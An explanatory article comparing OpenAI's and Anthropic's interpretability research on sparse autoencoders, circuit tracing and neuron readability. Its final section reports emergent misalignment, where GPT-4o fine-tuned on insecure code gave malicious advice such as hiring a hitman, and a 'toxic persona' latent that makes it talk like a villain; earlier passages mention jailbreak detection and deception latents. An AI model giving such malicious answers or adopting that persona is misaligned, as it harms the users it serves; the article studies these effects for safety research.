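# OpenAI and Anthropic interpretability compared: sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and personas

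## What are sparse autoencoders, and what did each company find with them?

Interpretability research tries to find out how a neural network gets from a question to an answer. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both worked on three interpretability problems: finding the concepts a model represents, tracing the steps by which it computes an answer, and explaining why its character can change. Both have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the first problem.

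A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations. Both companies' models are transformers, in which each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. These numbers must encode what the model has computed about the text so far, such as that it is in French or that the speaker is being sarcastic.

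Single neurons, the simple units that make up a layer, are mostly a bad place to look for a model's concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features (directions that stand for a recognisable concept) than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more at almost right angles. Features packed this way interfere with one another, but the interference stays small because any one passage involves few concepts. Each neuron then contributes to many features, so it responds to seemingly unrelated text.

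### How the method works

An SAE is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Take an activation vector $x$. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU function). That gives the sparse code $z$, which has one number for each unit, or latent, and is almost entirely zeros. The decoder holds one direction in activation space for every latent. It multiplies each direction by that latent's number and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

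$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Nobody specifies the concepts in advance, so people or another language model have to work out what each latent stands for by reading the texts that activate it. Anthropic's papers call the latents "features", which suggests that each one means something.

Good reconstruction is not enough. An SAE usually has many more latents than the activations have dimensions, so with all of them in use there are endless ways to rebuild $x$ exactly, nearly all of them meaningless. Training has to keep the code sparse as well. Anthropic did this with a penalty. The loss that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used is, averaged over the data,

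$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up how strongly the latents are active, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. The length of $d_i$ is there to close a loophole: without it, training could shrink every $z_i$, lengthen every $d_i$ to compensate, and escape the penalty with a code no sparser than before.

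The penalty has a side effect. Suppose that a single latent, with a direction of length 1, would rebuild $x$ best at an activation of 10. The loss $(10-z)^2 + \lambda z$ is lowest at $10 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 5$ the latent settles at 7.5. The penalty pulls down useful activations along with useless ones. This shrinkage is one reason why Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty in OpenAI's version. They took up an older rule, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero:

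$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2$$

The loss now contains only the reconstruction error, and the researcher sets the number of active latents, $k$, directly instead of tuning $\lambda$. However, this rule is rigid in that every token gets the same $k$, whether it is a comma or a person's name.

### Anthropic's one-layer model

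Anthropic's first demonstration, in October 2023, used a single-layer transformer with 512 neurons, about the smallest language model that still poses the problem. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of its neurons' activations. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues worked independently on the same approach, outside both companies, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

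The best evidence comes from latents whose meaning a computer can check. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this latent, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron is nearly as specific; the best match responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers switched the latent off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They found a similarly specific latent for DNA sequences.

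The paper acknowledges that those cases were hand-picked. For a broader check, one author scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. To test whether the method merely picks up patterns in the text, the team also trained an SAE on the model with its weights scrambled. That SAE produced many latents for single tokens, and others that the researchers could not make sense of. The richer latents therefore seem to depend on what the model has learned.

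*Towards Monosemanticity* also explains why Anthropic chose to analyze finished models rather than train ones that were easier to interpret. The team had tried training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That rules out superposition, yet individual neurons still responded to more than one concept. To see why, suppose one on-off neuron helps to predict four equally likely continuations. If it activates for just one of them, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If it activates for two, the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favors the neuron that responds to two continuations.

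### Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024

Researchers did not yet know whether SAEs would work on a commercial model. On 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained the SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

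One latent in Sonnet responds to errors in code, a more abstract concept than Arabic script. It activates on a misspelled variable name in Python, and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on a typo in English prose. It also activates on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function. The researchers then tried steering, which means changing the activations to change what the model does. When they held the latent at a high value, Sonnet reported an error in code that had none. When they gave Sonnet faulty code and held the latent at a strongly negative value, it gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. The latent evidently plays some part in how the model handles mistakes in code, and doesn't merely activate when they appear.

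The more famous example is a latent in the largest SAE that activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its maximum value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic also made a chatbot, Golden Gate Claude, that kept bringing the bridge into its answers.

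Anthropic, though, stressed safety. The paper lists latents for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, bias, biological weapons and security holes in code, and shows that steering with some of them changes what the model writes. It also warns against concluding much from the fact that these latents exist, since a model can represent lying without lying. That caution is right, because it would be more surprising if a model trained on a wide range of text had no representation of deception.

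The dictionary was far from complete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. Concepts that appeared more often in the training data were more likely to have their own latent. The chance reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. On that trend, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need roughly a billion live latents for an even chance of having its own.

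### GPT-4, June 2024

OpenAI published a paper on its own large SAE sixteen days later. Its authors included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had left the company in May. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network. Most of the paper is about how to build SAEs reliably and how to evaluate them.

Dead latents, which never activate over a sample of 10 million tokens, were a large part of the difficulty in building the SAEs. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in OpenAI's tests. The team reduced this by starting the encoder as the transpose (mirror image) of the decoder and by adding a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Only 7% of latents were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE.

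The paper's main findings are scaling laws, formulas that predict the reconstruction error from the size of the SAE. For GPT-4, the error falls smoothly as the number of latents $n$ and the number of active ones $k$ grow, down to a floor of $\exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$. With $k = 32$ the floor is about 0.20, so if the fit holds, about a fifth of the variance would stay unexplained however many latents the SAE had. Gao and colleagues suggest that this may be because the activations contain other kinds of structure, or noise. They also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error.

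OpenAI proposed four other measures of quality, since low reconstruction error was not the goal. The first puts the reconstruction back into the language model and measures how much its predictions suffer. The second looks for a latent matching each of 61 known concepts. The third tests whether a simple explanation predicts when a latent activates, and the fourth tests whether switching a latent off affects only a few of the model's possible next tokens. The third is easy to measure badly. For example, a latent might activate only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" would still score high on an older test because it covers every case where the latent activates, even though it also covers many where it doesn't.

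With the SAE's reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older metric, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from replacing the residual stream with zeros. Zeros damage the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores high. Bricken and colleagues had reported 79% on a similar metric for their one-layer model, but they zeroed only the layer of neurons, so the 79% and 98.2% are not comparable.

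OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), says that many latents had no clear meaning and that a full map of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of them. OpenAI released its code, along with SAEs for the small open model GPT-2 and a viewer for the GPT-4 latents. Anthropic did not disclose even Sonnet's size, for commercial and safety reasons.

### Which dictionary was bigger?

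| | Anthropic, May 2024 | OpenAI, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
| Where in the network | middle layer | five sixths of the way through |
| Sparsity from | L1 penalty | TopK |
| Latents in the largest SAE | about 34 million | 16 million |
| Dead | 65% | 7% |
| Live | about 12 million | about 15 million |
| Fidelity | at least 65% of variance explained | predictions like those of a model with 10% of the training compute |

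OpenAI got more live latents than Anthropic from a dictionary half the size, which is good evidence for OpenAI's training method. OpenAI used Anthropic's definition of "dead", so the counts are comparable in that respect. When Anthropic expanded its dictionary eightfold, from 4 to 34 million latents, the number of live latents grew only a little more than fourfold, so a larger share of the dictionary was dead.

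These results don't show that OpenAI understood GPT-4 better than Anthropic understood Sonnet. The two models differ, probably in size as well, the losses differ, and a layer near the output holds different information from one in the middle. A live latent also isn't necessarily meaningful. Larger SAEs often split a concept into finer pieces, as when one San Francisco latent in Anthropic's smallest SAE became eleven in its largest. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token, which could reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing. The fidelity figures can't be used to rank the companies either, because one measures how closely the reconstructed numbers match the originals and the other measures how well the model still predicts text.

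### Does the label fit the latent?

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 forum post by a researcher who had built SAEs elsewhere, objects to names such as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature". It points out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the text is irrelevant to the bridge in the median case where that latent is active. The name fits only at high activations, which the post estimates by eye at under a tenth of the total. The post also checked 22 safety-relevant latents from the 1-million-latent SAE and found counterparts for only 7 of them in the 34-million-latent one.

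Commenters replied that strong activations matter most, because removing weak ones does less harm to the model's predictions. They also said that the published lists of safety latents were never exhaustive, and one estimated an 80% chance that a proper search would find at least some of the missing counterparts. Templeton and colleagues had already made the same point about strong activations and reported that latents are less specific when they activate weakly.

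A label that holds only for strong activations is less of a problem for steering than for monitoring. Steering pushes a latent far above its normal range, where the label holds. An alarm on the "code error" latent, however, would go off constantly at a low threshold and miss real errors at a high one. OpenAI's TopK rule helps somewhat because it sets most weak activations to zero.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

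In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical task, with disappointing results. They tried to detect harmful requests to the open model Gemma 2, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They kept some jailbreaks out of the training data so they could test the detectors on new ones. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, was nearly perfect even on these. A detector using a single latent could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had lost information the task needed.

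The team paused its basic SAE research but did not call SAEs useless. Other groups had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simple baselines could match SAEs even at identifying misleading patterns in datasets, where SAEs had looked promising. Wu and colleagues found that prompting a model to bring up a concept worked better than steering it with a latent.

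Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, answer that all these tests start from a known concept. A reconstruction cannot hold more information than the original activations, so a probe on the original has an advantage. They argue that SAEs are useful when nobody knows what to look for, such as which concepts predict clicks on a headline or which ones a model uses when it adds two numbers. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, defended SAEs differently in the discussion under the DeepMind post. Marks regards them as "fancy clustering" that links the clusters only loosely to the model's internal workings, and thinks interpretability can be useful even when vague and approximate.

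These are fair defences of the tool, but they claim much less than the hope behind the 2024 papers, which was for something close to an inventory of what a model represents. The DeepMind team had expected SAEs to do well because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be harder to fool with new disguises, but that prediction failed. Another commenter under the same post liked SAEs for a first look at a model, but thought it unclear whether they beat other ways of generating hypotheses, some of which require fewer resources. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, the DeepMind team said it should have judged its SAEs by practical tasks all along, rather than by reconstruction and sparsity.

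### SAEs in 2026

Doubts about measurement have since grown. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, so the directions each SAE found could be checked against the true ones. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three recent SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. TopK, the rule OpenAI chose, did much better but still recovered only 43%.

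The same researchers then trained SAEs on real models with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. On standard tests these nearly matched normal SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model. The mildest version was less random than this description suggests, because each decoder direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that began at right angles to a concept could therefore end up 53 degrees from it, which is a substantial alignment in a space of thousands of dimensions. Even so, a test that barely distinguishes such a latent from a fully trained one is weak. The researchers didn't test Anthropic's or OpenAI's own SAEs, but both companies relied on similar measures.

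SAEs remain in use, mostly for the exploratory work that Peng and colleagues recommend. OpenAI, for example, used one to investigate a change in GPT-4o's character. Anthropic has meanwhile built a method that doesn't use a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's post for general readers, says the company learned a great deal from SAEs but that such tools "don't speak for themselves", because somebody still has to interpret the output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni (whose negative results are described above) and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Like an SAE, the method converts activations into a restricted code and tests how much can be recovered, but it uses English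 as the code.

Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of that model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The method's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The descriptions can be wrong, however. For a passage about a historical dynasty, they may name a king the passage never mentions. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several neighbouring tokens and confirm them by other means.

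## How does each company trace the steps of a model's computation?

An SAE shows which concepts are present at one point in a network, but not how the model arrived at them or what it does with them next. For example, a latent for Texas could be active while a model answers a question about Dallas but not affect the answer. To find out how a model uses such concepts, researchers look for circuits, sets of connected parts that together carry out a behaviour.

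In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published different ways of tracing the steps of a model's computation. Anthropic took a model that was already trained and built an approximate copy of it from parts that are easier to understand. OpenAI trained new models that were simpler from the start.

### Anthropic's replacement model

The two main blocks in each transformer layer are the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which contains the neurons and works on each token separately. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Its units, which Anthropic calls features, are much like an SAE's latents. But an SAE reconstructs the activations it takes in, whereas a transcoder takes an MLP block's input and predicts the block's output, so it stands in for a step of the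 computation.

"Cross-layer" means that a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output there, then

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

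JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimizes the prediction error over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. The links across layers shorten the explanations, because with a separate transcoder for each layer, a concept that the model keeps reinforcing appears as a new feature in layer after layer. For one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder.

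Replacing every MLP block with the transcoder produces the replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test was harder than average because the team kept only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Even so, a replacement that differs from the original on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer.

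The team therefore corrects the copy for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply the exact difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values in the original model. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output, but only because the corrections force it to, so it may still reach the answer in a different way.

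Freezing these parts and the scaling factors that keep activations in range makes one feature's influence on another equal to the source feature's activation times the weight between them. For example, if a "Dallas" feature is active at 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the Texas feature's input. That input is the sum of all such contributions, and the Texas feature activates if the sum passes its threshold. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges between the prompt's tokens, the features, the error nodes and the possible outputs.

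Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the parts with little direct or indirect influence on the output. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. Researchers then use their judgement to group similar features by hand.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Haiku completed with "Austin". The model might have first worked out that the state was Texas, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

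The graph contains both a route through Texas and a shortcut that skips it. In the longer route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which promote "Austin". Features for the word "capital" also activate a group of features that promotes the names of capitals in general, including "Austin".

A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Haiku. They inhibited each group of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" group, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" group made Haiku name things that were not capitals.

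They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step, since the swap would not be expected to produce California's capital if Haiku had only memorized a link from Dallas to Austin. Swapping in places that are not US states also worked in some cases, but needed a stronger intervention.

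A less expected finding from this method was that Haiku apparently picks some rhymes in advance. In one couplet, it rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Changing them there altered the last word of the second line, but changing them elsewhere had no effect. The team found such features in only about half of the poems it examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed them.

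### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those the team thinks it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. For Haiku, the transcoder's normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Error nodes represent what the transcoder fails to reconstruct, but they have no incoming edges, so a path can't be traced back past them.

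The method also treats attention patterns as fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between two tokens but not why the model moved it. When the 18-layer model completed the acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already supplied, the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mattered mainly by affecting where the model attended.

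Long chains are also less reliable than single steps. When the team made the same change in the corrected copy and in the real model, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew with each further layer. Changing Haiku's final answer is therefore better evidence than plausible arrows in a graph, however many there are. Researchers from several organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since joined Anthropic in replicating and extending the graphs, according to a joint account on Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability tools.

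### OpenAI's sparse models

Anthropic had tried to train more readable models by limiting which neurons could be active, without success. OpenAI mainly limited the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels (single positions in the residual stream), which makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many of them.

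The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In another, it must follow a variable name with `.add` if the variable began as a set, or `+=` if it began as a string.

For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% on the right token ($e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$). It built circuits from very small parts, such as single neurons and channels, and fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense (ordinary) model with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit from the network badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well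 as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow completely:

1. The first MLP block turns the opening quotation mark into two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a quotation mark is there. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark from the end of the string.
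3. The head copies the type signal to the current position, and its sign determines which mark the model writes.

This account does not depend on a second network's approximation, and it includes the attention step, which Anthropic's graphs do not explain. However, the circuit's two neurons and two attention channels also do other work. They have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them.

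Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing nested lists to predict an error in the full model. The model has to write two closing brackets if one list sits inside another. One attention head marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far, and a second head treats a high enough average as a sign of nesting. But the average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, while the same two among 100 tokens give 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the model to mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the full model did, as did dense models of similar ability.

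This is the best evidence in the paper that sparse models can help researchers understand ordinary ones, because the circuit predicted a failure that nobody had built in. It doesn't prove that the dense models count in the same way, since another mechanism could also fail on long lists. The simplified description of the bracket circuit also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges between them. The team chose the three circuits it interpreted by hand because they looked simple, and it spent about a day on each.

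### The price of each approach

Anthropic can examine a model that people use, on nearly any prompt, but each graph explains only one answer. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read the transcoder's weights directly, which would cover every prompt, but interference between features made most of the weights hard to interpret. The approach worked for adding small numbers, where some features track the rough size of the answer and others compute its last digit (a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives one ending in 5).

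OpenAI's circuits cover a whole task and leave far less unexplained, but the models are tiny. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and the team had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

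The proposed remedy is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connect them with bridges. Before each attention and MLP block, one part of a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another part translates them back. The bridges are trained to translate accurately. Training also runs hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through, and rewards them for matching the dense model's predictions. If this works, a researcher can find a concept in the sparse model, which is easier to interpret, and edit it in the dense one.

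The team tried two such edits on a four-layer dense model. In the first, it changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and carried the change across the bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to write a single mark. A similar edit, to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These tests show that the bridge can find a useful direction in the dense model, which steering with an SAE can also do, but not that the dense model contains the same circuit. OpenAI suggests building bridged models for narrow subjects that matter for safety, such as deception, instead of trying to explain everything a frontier model does.

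OpenAI objects to starting from learned features, as Anthropic does, because they hide complicated computation that researchers only partly understand. The resulting circuit may then reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model. In an example from Anthropic's own paper, which used a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several steps. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer, so this interaction disappeared from the graph. If Haiku computes in such loops, the simpler graph is less accurate. The objection also applies to bridges, though, because a bridged sparse model is a learned stand-in for the dense model.

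### Is a translation needed at all?

Arora, Wu and colleagues at the nonprofit Transluce and at Stanford traced circuits directly through the neurons of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). They questioned both companies' assumption that an ordinary model's neurons are too tangled to use this way. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had mostly used the output of an MLP block, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs. In a test of subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" after "the parents"), about 200 neurons accounted for almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

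They also repeated the Dallas experiment. They picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones. The 23 fell into six groups like those in Haiku, and steering five of the six groups changed Llama's top answer in the expected way. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

That raises doubts about whether Anthropic's transcoders are worth the compute needed to train them, although the numerical comparison was with SAEs, not with cross-layer transcoders, which had clearly beaten neurons in Anthropic's own tests. Arora and colleagues reply that those tests used a weak version of the neuron method, which zeroed all weakly active neurons. Nobody has settled that point. Their circuits are also hard to read, because they needed about 100,000 edges between neurons to keep just over 80% of the model's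 preference.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata makes a much broader claim, that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the classic examples of neurons that mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the idea that neurons mix concepts in this way. One example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Cammarata thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. After changes to the same model's architecture, but not its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

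For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many of the apparent oddities came from neurons that had started with one idea and expanded to related ones. One began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include.

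The essay attracted wide attention, including from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Others were unimpressed. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works.

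In November, Goodfire published firmer evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, or "experts". Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which made the predictions much easier than if they had closely resembled the passages that most activate the neuron.

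The 92.2% figure looks less impressive in light of a wider test. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same loss limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's test also left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert, its model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. A person could not follow an explanation with hundreds of thousands of parts, even if every neuron had a clear label.

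testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that such results depend on the prompts studied. The field's original purpose was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, and ordinary text contains few of those. Goodfire's averages therefore say least about the cases that matter most for safety.

Part of the dispute may disappear if superposition occurs in the residual stream but not among the neurons, as Linsefors (2026) expects in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors reasons that the need to compress is greatest in the residual stream, and that interference everywhere would create too much noise. On this view, SAEs trained on the residual stream could be useful even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

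If dense neurons are readable, the benefit of OpenAI's expensive training is open to question. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights in the MLP blocks. They set a weight to zero, had a language model describe the text where this changed the predictions, and then restored the weight only where the description applied. A good description should recover most of the lost performance without applying to most of the text, and this should also hold on new text.

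By the strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's released model passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on different data. In a fairer comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and training text, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to interpret, but most of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model remain unexplained, even though its circuits for a few chosen tasks are clear.

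## How does each company explain and correct changes in a model's character?

Circuit tracing explains one answer or one narrow task at a time. A change in a model's character affects its answers on many subjects, so both companies have looked for the cause in broader patterns of activations.

Much of this research began with a result from outside both companies. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes that the user had not asked for and that no comment pointed out. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user complained about a husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a set of selected questions, it gave misaligned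 answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The team first reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025, and later found a rate of about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to use in teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intention the code implies matters more than the code itself.

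### OpenAI compares GPT-4o before and after

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had the same effect as insecure code. To find out what had changed inside the model, they compared its activations before and after the training:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.
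2. They gave 44 questions to GPT-4o before and after the bad training, and measured how much each latent's average activation had changed.
3. They ranked the latents by their average increase over nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000.
4. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, and picked the ten that made it most misaligned while leaving no more than 10% of its answers incoherent.
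5. They read the texts that activated those ten most strongly.

The latent with the strongest effect, which OpenAI named the "toxic persona" latent, was tenth in the ranking. In ordinary text, it activates most on the speech of morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates most on jailbreaks that ask the model to play somebody else. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model talk like a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

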